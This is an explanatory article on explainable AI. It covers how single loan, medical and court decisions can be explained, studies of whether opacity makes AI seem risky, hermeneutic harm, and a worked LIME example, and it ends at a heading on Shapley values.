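# Explaining a single AI prediction or recommendation, and the risks explanations are meant to address

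## What it means to explain one output, and which risks explanations are for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why an AI system produced its output. Some methods describe a system as a whole, while others explain a single case, such as a refused loan, a flagged scan or a recommended product. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms.

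Suppose a bank runs its loan applications through a model, the model's output for one applicant is a refusal, and she asks why. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, lists answers a lender might give her. The bank could tell her only that an AI system was involved, describe where the system fits in its procedures, list the data that went in, state how much income weighs across all applications or how much it weighed in hers, or give her the formulas that turned her data into a score. All of these answers could be true, but most would not help her understand why she was refused.

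Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, proposed a narrower standard in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They define an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or determined the output. In practice, it has to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A loan applicant might learn that her debts counted most, that a higher income would have made no difference, or that a neighbour with a similar file got the loan because of a longer credit history. A list of factors lets an outsider check whether the lender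 used any that the law forbids, and comparing similar cases shows whether the lender is consistent.

Explanations also take time, and people do not demand them for everything. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors mostly do not, because they are less likely to make errors and their time is more valuable. They find that people feel entitled to an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when discovering an error would be useful, and when they have some reason to suspect one. A surprising loan refusal meets all three conditions.

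### Why the model does not supply the reason

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, for instance "refuse if monthly debts exceed half of income", and anyone with access to the program can read it. In machine learning, people define the prediction task and collect past cases, and an algorithm then searches for the decision rule that performs best on them (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021, *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*). In a neural network, that rule consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) attribute the difficulty of understanding such a rule to the way the network spreads its patterns over potentially billions of parameters and combines them in non-linear ways. No single parameter stands for "too much debt". The effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so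 an extra thousand in income might get one application approved but make no difference to another. An applicant could have a complete printout of the parameters and still not know why the bank turned her down.

Developers face much the same problem. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

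A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot tell how it arrived at its output. Complexity can cause this, but so can secrecy, since even a simple model is opaque to people who never see it. Górski cites COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend. Its algorithm was proprietary, and the courts accepted that the program went unexplained as long as there was a separate rationale for the decision.

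### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. The two can differ for the same applicant. In Górski's example, a model gives income half of the total weight across all cases, but credit history decides one of them. An applicant given only the global figure would misunderstand why she was refused. Local explanations are often easier to produce, because a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave simply around a single case. Carrillo and colleagues point out that an analyst can also combine many local explanations to build towards a global picture.

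Some models can be read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For other models, analysts rely on post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces an account of what the model did after it has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warn that this account may not match the true basis of the prediction. They add that readable models also have limits. When two inputs move together, as income and rent usually do, the weight on each no longer shows what that input contributed.

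One reason not to use readable models everywhere is that they tend to be less accurate on complex problems, according to Mumuni and Mumuni. They say that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Lending may often be one of these simpler problems. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, though they value the readability mainly for improving the model and do little with it for customers.

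Explanation also differs from justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri, defines an explanation as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as showing why the decision is right and just. It treats the explanation as part of the justification. Górski separates the two more sharply. People expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to disclose which neurons fired during deliberation. He wants the same from a bank, and thinks a technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a consumer. But the applicant needs the factors as well as the argument, because a bank could write a respectable justification without knowing what its model had responded to. If the model had responded to the applicant's age, the justification would conceal that.

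Most of the technical debate depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match what the model did. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on the explanation.

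An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the faithfulness of readable models as a claim that needs testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions.

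### Who is asking

An explanation that is useful to one reader may not help another. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner who asks her bank why it refused her a loan and receives an "AI Decision Report", a huge data file she doesn't know how to open. The bank's technical staff can use the file to verify that the decision met their standards, but she can't use it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts readers by what they know and what they are trying to do, a scheme that reduces to three audiences.

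The operator is the loan officer, doctor or teacher who must accept or reject the output. Operators usually know their own field well but know little about the model, and they work under time pressure. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes their choice as whether to rely on a claim, challenge it or escalate it. They therefore need help judging quickly whether the output in front of them is sound. Some of what they want to know lies outside the model. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), which looked at what doctors and teachers wanted to know, one doctor asked to see the cost of medications next to the system's output, to judge whether patients could afford the treatment.

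The person affected may never use the system and often knows little about lending or machine learning. She needs an explanation she can understand and act on, whether through recourse or contestability. Recourse means steps that would get her a better decision next time, and contestability means being able to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. An explanation can offer one without the other. In one of Górski's examples, a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved his loan had he been 50 or younger. He has no recourse, since he cannot become younger, but he may have a strong argument in court. In another, the lender advises the applicant to cancel some credit cards, which gives him recourse but no grounds for contesting the decision.

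Developers and auditors study a single output mainly to learn about the system that produced it. A developer wants to find and fix faults, so the explanation must be technically detailed and highly faithful to the system. A plausible but inaccurate explanation would lead to the wrong fix. An auditor checks fairness and compliance and has to reconstruct what the system did, preferably without relying on the vendor's cooperation. Both groups also need global explanations, which matter less to the other two audiences. Dhar and colleagues count developers and auditors separately and note that one person can hold several of these roles.

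### The risks

People ask for explanations partly because a model can be right for the wrong reason. It may rely on a coincidence in its training data and then fail wherever the coincidence no longer holds. Researchers call this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' posture. A model that flags lung disease might have learned to recognise the scanner of a hospital with many sick patients. Its accuracy on that hospital's scans would look excellent, and the error would go undetected until somebody saw which part of the image the model was using.

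Discrimination can be hidden in the same way, behind an input that does not mention the protected group. Earnest, a student loan company, used a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate associated with a particular college. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), the state alleged that this variable made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Sometimes even specialists cannot find which features of the input reveal the protected group. IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI* (2025) describes how researchers confirmed that several models could predict patients' race from medical images with high accuracy, but could not work out what in the images made this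 possible.

Other risks come from how operators respond to the system. One is overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of drivers who have accidents while following incorrect GPS directions. In the far more serious Dutch childcare benefits cases, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and according to Górski, the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". The opposite failure is rejecting good advice, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning on a scan because nothing on the screen shows what prompted it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* traces the distinction to human-factors research of the 1990s, which called the two failures misuse and disuse of automation. Explanations are supposed to reduce both, which is harder than reducing either alone, because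 anything that makes operators more trusting in general will reduce disuse but increase misuse. IBM lists over-trust among the possible effects of a wrong explanation.

A person may also have no way to correct a decision. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a company that sells candidate rankings to large employers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that it compiled reports on them from online sources and gave them no chance to correct errors. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, adds the allegation that the system labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviewed their applications. These are only allegations, but they show why an explanation matters to a remedy, since applicants cannot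 dispute labels they have never seen.

Responsibility can disappear in a similar way. One firm supplies the data, another trains the model, a lender buys the score and an employee confirms it, and each can blame the next. Górski notes that each may understand only their own part of the system. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore calls for records of the data, the model version, the output and the human operator's decision. These records supplement an explanation and are also needed to produce one, because a lender that has since replaced its model cannot use the new one to explain last year's refusal.

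Another risk is that a person may be unable to make sense of what happened to them, even if the decision was correct and fair. Rebera and colleagues call this "hermeneutic harm" when it lasts long enough to cause emotional or psychological pain.

### Perceived risk and actual risk

How dangerous a system seems may not match how often it does harm. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and suggested that the bank, Goldman Sachs, used a "black box" algorithm. A customer service agent could not explain the difference, and many others joined the complaint. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no violation of fair lending law (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Women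 and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. When the department asked about the individual complainants, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

In that case, the bank's decisions were opaque to its customers, and a plain answer at the outset might have prevented much of the alarm. The finding is limited, however, because comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics cannot reveal unfairness that has already shaped those characteristics. The department itself wrote of bias inherent in credit scoring and called unequal access to credit a systemic problem.

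If the allegations against Earnest are right, the case shows the opposite danger. An applicant had little chance of noticing that the default rate at her college counted against her. The Attorney General's Office also alleged that the company sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. A false notice could reassure an applicant while the harm continued. The case ended in a settlement, so the allegations remain unproven.

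An explanation can therefore change perceived risk without changing actual risk, or the reverse. A polite explanation of an unfair refusal may calm the applicant without making the refusal fairer, while an accurate one may justifiably alarm her. Surveys of worry and trust measure perceived risk. Measuring actual risk requires error rates, comparisons between groups and records of what happened to people afterwards, which are harder to obtain. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks.

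## Whether opaque systems seem risky because people cannot make sense of them

A common argument for explainable AI is that when people cannot make sense of an output, the system seems dangerous to them, so they reject it. An explanation would prevent this by letting them make sense of the output. Any one of these steps could be wrong. People might find a system baffling and still think it safe, or think it risky and use it anyway because it is useful. An explanation might also calm them for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

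### Two theories behind the claim

The idea that poorly understood things seem riskier comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who in the late 1970s began asking laypeople to rate hazards such as nuclear power and motor vehicles. Their approach, the psychometric model, uses rating scales to measure the risk people perceive, whereas engineers usually calculate risk from probabilities and losses. The ratings varied mainly along two dimensions, dread and how unknown a hazard was. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal. Unknown hazards were new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed to them. An opaque model looks like an unknown hazard, but dread predicted laypeople's overall judgments of risk better than the unknown dimension did, so Slovic's results only partly support the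 idea that opaque systems seem risky because people don't understand them.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick described a mechanism he called "sensemaking", in which people surprised by an event build an account of it, usually afterwards, that lets them carry on. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, looks for a story that reconciles the refusal with what she knew about her finances. If she finds none, she doesn't know what happened or what to do next. Weick thought plausibility mattered more than accuracy in such a story, so an explanation could end her confusion and still be wrong about the model.

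Research on attitudes to AI fits these theories loosely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) applied the psychometric model to 1,100 people in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 brief scenarios of what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Perceived risk and perceived benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how positively people valued the scenarios, and benefit was the stronger predictor (standardised coefficient 0.71, against −0.50 for risk). This suggests people will accept something that seems risky if it also seems useful enough. The 96.4% figure probably overstates the relationship, because the same people rated risk, benefit and value one after another, and a general liking or dislike of AI would shift all three answers together.

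The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues (2024) that linked familiarity and trust to lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. The same team later compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts, and the experts saw less risk and more benefit (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). But the 2025 paper also cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as more risky. The experts' lower perceived risk is hard to attribute to understanding individual outputs, because even developers often cannot say why a complex model gave a particular one. The experts may be used to such systems, or people who like AI may be more likely to make a career of it.

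### The feeling of understanding

Correlations like these cannot show whether a lack of understanding causes people to reject a system. To test that, researchers have to change how well people think they understand the system and see whether rejection changes. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, did this in five experiments with 2,699 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

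Participants first rated how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, examines skin scans for signs of cancer. They then wrote out the steps and rated their understanding again. Trying to explain something tends to reveal gaps, and the ratings fell, more for the doctor than for the algorithm. People had overestimated how well they understood doctors. In two further experiments, participants believed they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's. In the last two experiments, the less people felt they understood the algorithm, the less willing they were to use it.

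Those last two experiments also tested whether an explanation would reduce the reluctance, by showing some participants a brief visual account of how the doctor or the algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One version showed the software comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless moles and a library of cancerous ones, then classifying it as low-risk or high-risk. In one experiment, participants who saw no explanation rated their willingness to use the service at an average of 5.18 out of 7 for a doctor and 4.61 for an algorithm. Among those who saw one, the averages were 5.32 and 5.31, so the reluctance had disappeared. In the other experiment, the explanation narrowed the gap between doctor and algorithm from 1.08 points to 0.58.

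Cadario and colleagues then bought Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app, which Google displayed 14,013 times. The click rate was 3.29% when the advertisement stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and 6.36% when it stated that the algorithm checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Clicking does not show that someone would trust a diagnosis, and a more specific advertisement may attract people for other reasons, but the result suggests that the effect also occurs outside questionnaires.

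This is the best evidence that not understanding an algorithm makes people reject it, but it supports a narrower claim than the one about explaining outputs. The diagrams described how the software works in general, not why it had flagged a particular mole. The experiments also measured how well people felt they understood. The same diagram would have suited a good mole detector or a bad one, and would presumably have made people more willing to use either.

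Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same illusion in courts and recruitment as well as in medicine. They ran three experiments with about 400 people each. Half of the participants rated their understanding straight away, and the other half first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker works.

| Average understanding, from 1 to 7 | Human | Algorithm | Human, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
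|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI images | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

After people had tried to put their understanding into words, most of the human advantage disappeared for the judge and the radiologist, but a gap of 0.8 points remained for the recruiter.

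Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly from projection. People imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way, but they are less inclined to assume this of an algorithm. To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that people find it very difficult. Those who heard it was easy overestimated their understanding of a judge by 1.38 points and of an algorithm by 0.72. Among those who heard it was difficult, the overestimate fell to 0.48 for the judge but hardly changed for the algorithm. In another experiment, participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. This cut their overestimate for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36, but again did not affect their overestimate for the algorithm.

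People therefore seem to hold opacity against a system partly because they compare it with a human they wrongly believe they understand. Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether the law holds algorithms to an unreasonably high standard. They cite Eric Loomis, who challenged his prison sentence because nobody could tell him how a proprietary program had rated him likely to reoffend, and they point out that judges assess defendants every day without explaining how. But people's mistaken belief that they understand judges could equally be a reason to ask more of judges. An opaque model also differs from an opaque judge in scale, because a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores.

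Projection can also make people trust algorithms more. Bonezzi and colleagues note that someone inclined to prefer candidates of their own gender may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust the software more. Both sets of experiments mainly measured people's sense of understanding, their willingness to use a service and their trust. The intermediate step, in which a system people don't understand comes to seem dangerous, was mostly assumed.

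### When an explanation has a price

People can easily say they want an explanation when it appears to have no drawback. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that had to weigh explanation against accuracy. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors questioned expert witnesses and deliberated for five days, then voted on which of three systems to use in four situations. An "expert system" explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert. A "random forest" matched the human expert and gave a partial explanation. A deep learning system was more accurate than the human expert but gave no explanation.

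| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical situations, jurors valued accuracy because it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. Where jurors favoured explanation, they mainly wanted recourse and oversight, so that people could learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and humans could find and correct bias in the system. In the stroke and kidney cases, jurors chose the opaque system because they considered it safer, which contradicts the claim that opacity makes a system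 seem dangerous.

Thirty-six people are too few for precise percentages, and the two juries differed on recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three options. The researchers also set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, without claiming that real systems perform that way. Where a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, people do not have to choose between accuracy and readability.

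Surveys on health care seem to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. In this conjoint survey, respondents chose repeatedly between options that combined several features, and the researchers inferred from the choices how much each feature mattered. A physician's responsibility for the final decision had 46.8% of the total weight, explainability 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8%, and the system's performance only 6.6%.

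The low figure for performance is due in large part to the study's design. A feature's weight depends on how far apart its best and worst levels are, and the worst performance level was equal to a physician's, so respondents could chothe explainable system without accepting worse care than they already received. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including systems worse than a physician would probably have changed the result. In the juries, by contrast, the fully explained system was worse than a human expert. Someone could consistently take both positions by requiring a system to be at least as good as a doctor and, among systems that meet that standard, preferring an explainable one.

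The Danish survey also described how explainable the system was by comparing it with a physician. Most of the drop in the system's appeal came when its decisions became less explainable than a physician's (1.38 points on the survey's preference scale), and removing the explanation altogether lowered its appeal by only another 0.57. The respondents mainly wanted the system to be as explainable as their doctors. If people overestimate how well they understand doctors, as the experiments on skin cancer and MRI scans suggest, the respondents were holding the software to a level of understanding they had never had of their doctors' decisions.

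Other surveys fall between these results. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a conjoint survey in dermatology by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had already used AI, at 29.5% to 16.0%, which does not fit the idea that familiarity makes explanations less important. The paper also reports work by Benda and colleagues, in which 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was 90% accurate, and 57.8% were still uncomfortable when its accuracy was above 98%. Higher accuracy therefore reduced discomfort even without an explanation.

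People in different roles also weigh these features differently. Ploug and colleagues cite a survey of industry experts choosing a system to help maintain aircraft turbines, in which performance had 61% of the weight and explainability 20%.

In all of these studies, researchers raised the subject of explanation with participants. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, looked instead at what users bring up themselves, using 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the problems users described into seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Failures of validity and reliability, such as false answers, made up about 61% of the reported risks, and problems with explainability and interpretability 1.23%. Some users did not want more explanation. One speculated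 that the average user wants summaries rather than the full reasoning, and others cared about explanation only when the stakes were high.

The figure of 1.23% probably understates concern about opacity. Some complaints about opaque systems may have been counted under "accountable and transparent", a separate category with 16.1% of reports. The sorting also disagreed with human coders on 13% of a sample of 200 entries, and that error rate could greatly distort such a small category. More fundamentally, a count of complaints measures only what people notice. Readers can often see that an answer is false, but people harmed by a hidden factor in a credit model don't know to complain about it. Chatbot users can also ask again or check an answer elsewhere, which a defendant or a refused applicant cannot do with a decision.

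The results therefore differ largely because the studies measured different things. The conjoint surveys show that people value explanations when performance is acceptable, and the juries show that many will give them up in medicine to avoid errors. The Reddit counts show that chatbot users seldom complain about opacity. None of these findings shows that opacity is the main source of perceived risk, and for chatbots unreliable answers seem to matter far more.

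### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

A recent study of imagined court rulings supports the last step of the chain, in which an explanation reduces rejection. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release on the study, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned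 how it had reached its recommendation.

The difference between 4.46 and 4.33 is small, so a general account of the system did almost as much as an account of the individual case. This would be odd if people mainly needed to make sense of their own outcome. The researchers attribute most of the effect to respect. Participants who received an explanation felt that the court had treated them with more respect, and this accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. These percentages are statistical inferences from questionnaire answers, because the researchers varied the explanation but not the respect.

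Respect has similar effects where no AI is involved. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports a survey of defendants in Dutch criminal cases, in which those who felt more fairly treated at their hearings trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. An explanation of an AI-assisted ruling may thus work partly by showing respect, which courts could also do in other ways.

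People also have reasons to reject an AI judge that have little to do with opacity. In an experiment on divorce cases, *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports that people were much less willing to go to court if an algorithm would decide the case (a difference of one standard deviation), although they expected it to be faster and cheaper. They trusted the algorithm least when a case was complicated for psychological reasons. This seems to reflect doubt that software can handle human matters more than frustration at a missing explanation.

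Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose courts make 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. If an explanation lowers that share to 40% for right and wrong rulings alike, 90 people avoid a hopeless appeal, but another 10 wrong rulings go unchallenged. The explanation would be a clear improvement only if it discouraged people with weak cases without making those with strong cases less willing to appeal. To find out, researchers would have to include rulings with known errors and test whether an explanation helps participants spot them. Experiments on overreliance test whether explanations help operators spot an AI system's errors.

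Making a system seem less risky has some value in itself, because unfounded fear is unpleasant and can keep people from getting a useful medical test. But it is a benefit only if the system deserves the added trust, and a court or company that measures success by how few people complain has an incentive to give soothing explanations.

### Harm from not being able to make sense of a decision

Rebera and colleagues describe hermeneutic harm, the lasting pain of being unable to make sense of an event. This harm can occur whether or not it changes what people think of AI. They treat it as secondary because it arises when someone tries to cope with an earlier event, much as trauma can follow a mugging. The earlier event need not be objectively harmful.

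Rebera and colleagues take their account of making sense from the psychologist Crystal Park. People have general expectations about how the world works and how others should treat them, and they also form an understanding of each particular event. When the two conflict, they can reinterpret the event or revise their expectations. An explanation may help with either, but is not guaranteed to. Attributing an event to "bad luck" explains almost nothing, yet it can be enough to let someone move on. Like Weick, Rebera and colleagues treat truth as secondary. An account can settle the conflict as long as it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could therefore relieve hermeneutic harm, so relief is not evidence that an explanation was accurate.

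This kind of harm is much older than AI. Rebera and colleagues cite research showing that a lack of information prolonged the grief of murder victims' families in unsolved cases. They also quote what Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

For AI, Rebera and colleagues rely on imagined cases. In one, a highly qualified job applicant is summarily rejected, and the company's staff tell him that nobody can say which data the system used or how it weighed them. He cannot reconcile the rejection with his belief that he was a strong candidate. Rebera and colleagues think explanation methods could help here, but they doubt that these methods will always succeed, because the available tools only approximate what an opaque model does. A bad explanation may even make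 matters worse by showing people how little of the decision they can understand, as in their example of the business owner who received an unreadable data file from her bank.

In another version of her story, the bank manager invites her in, goes through the application in detail, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still doesn't get the loan and may disagree with the bank's criteria, but she can make sense of the refusal, partly because the manager's conduct showed that the bank took her seriously. Rebera and colleagues argue that software lacks the social intelligence to do this fully, and that if it imitated the manager, the insincerity could itself be a problem. Requiring a person to deliver every explanation would meet the need but remove much of the reason for automating the decision.

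The Dublin experiment supports them on the importance of respect. It also suggests that an explanation can convey some respect even without a sympathetic manager, although participants only imagined losing a case, which is very different from actually losing one.

Their strongest argument concerns people who already have a complete explanation. A self-driving car calculates that braking for a pedestrian would probably cause a multi-vehicle crash, so it hits and severely injures her. In a second example, an autonomous weapon fires into a crowd of civilians because it has tentatively identified an enemy leader, who turns out not to be there. The injured pedestrian may know exactly why the car hit her, but she cannot accept that a machine weighed her body against other outcomes at all. More detail about the calculation would not help, since it would only confirm that the car weighed her injury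 in this way.

These cases show that an explanation may not be enough, but not how often AI causes this kind of harm. Rebera and colleagues offer no measurements, and their definition requires prolonged pain, which most people who are refused a loan probably do not suffer. The car example depends more on deliberate sacrifice than on AI, since a pedestrian might find the same decision just as hard to accept from a human driver. Rebera and colleagues consider letting owners program their cars with their own ethical priorities, but this would not protect other people on the road. A pedestrian who believes that nobody may be sacrificed for the greater good could still step in front of a car whose owner had chosen to minimise total harm.

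## Methods that score how much each input counted

One way to explain an output is to give each input a number stating how much it contributed. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for calculating these attributions, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Three common ones, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, work in quite different ways. A small loan model makes the differences easy to see, because a reader can check every figure by hand. With all amounts in thousands, the bank calculates:

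Score = 20 + income − 0.5 × debt − 10 if the applicant has missed a payment − 10 more if the applicant has missed a payment and has a debt above 20

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 30 and one missed payment, so she scores 20 + 30 − 15 − 10 − 10 = 15 and the bank refuses her. The baseline is another applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payment. He scores 20 + 40 − 5 = 55, so the bank approves him. The gap between their scores is 40 points.

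Because of the formula's last term, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points when debt is low and by 20 when it is high, so measuring its effect requires choosing a comparison first. An analyst can use LIME or SHAP without knowing the formula, as long as the bank lets them submit made-up applications and see the scores.

### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". In this method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the analyst fits a simple surrogate model to the original model's behaviour near a single case, and the surrogate serves as the explanation. For the refused applicant, there are four steps:

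1. Perturb. The analyst creates perhaps several thousand artificial applicants by randomly changing her details. One might have an income of 28, a debt of 33 and a missed payment, and another an income of 31, a debt of 27 and no missed payment.
2. Query. The analyst runs them all through the bank's model. These two score 11.5 and 37.5.
3. Weight by closeness. Artificial applicants who resemble the real one count for more. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. If σ is 5, an artificial applicant at distance 5 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 10 has a weight of only 0.02.
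4. Fit. The analyst looks for the linear model whose scores come closest to the bank's, minimising the weighted sum of squared differences. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many inputs the surrogate may use, so that people can take it in.

Suppose all the artificial applicants have debts above 20. In that range, the bank's score is exactly 20 + income − 0.5 × debt, minus 20 for a missed payment. The surrogate therefore recovers a slope of 1 for income, a slope of −0.5 for debt and an effect of −20 for the missed payment. These correctly describe how the model treats applicants like her.

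The result changes if the analyst samples more widely. Suppose half of the artificial applicants have debts of 10 and half have debts of 30, half of each group have missed a payment, income varies independently, and all applicants count equally. The best linear fit then has a slope of −0.75 for debt and an effect of −15 for a missed payment. Neither value is correct for any applicant, because the true effect of a missed payment is −10 or −20, and debt has a slope of −0.5 everywhere except at the threshold. The surrogate also gives the real applicant 17.5 points instead of 15. It has averaged over two kinds of behaviour, and a reader can't tell this from the list of weights.

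Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate for a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the artificial cases and showing users the result. In the wide sample, this check would reveal errors of 2.5 points. But it covers only the sampled cases, so an analyst who had sampled only debts above 20 would see a perfect fit and might not realise that the rule changes at 20.

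According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), LIME's default software divides inputs into ranges before it fits the surrogate. Its numbers are therefore often not slopes, and the explanation would refer to having a debt within a certain range. For text, the analyst deletes words, and for images, greys out patches of similar pixels. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, reports that analysts of time series often use features such as moving averages. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot explain that label, because the colour is everywhere in the picture.

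Even so, a surrogate's weights do not have to be exact to show a developer that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94% of posts it had not been trained on. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

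### Shapley values

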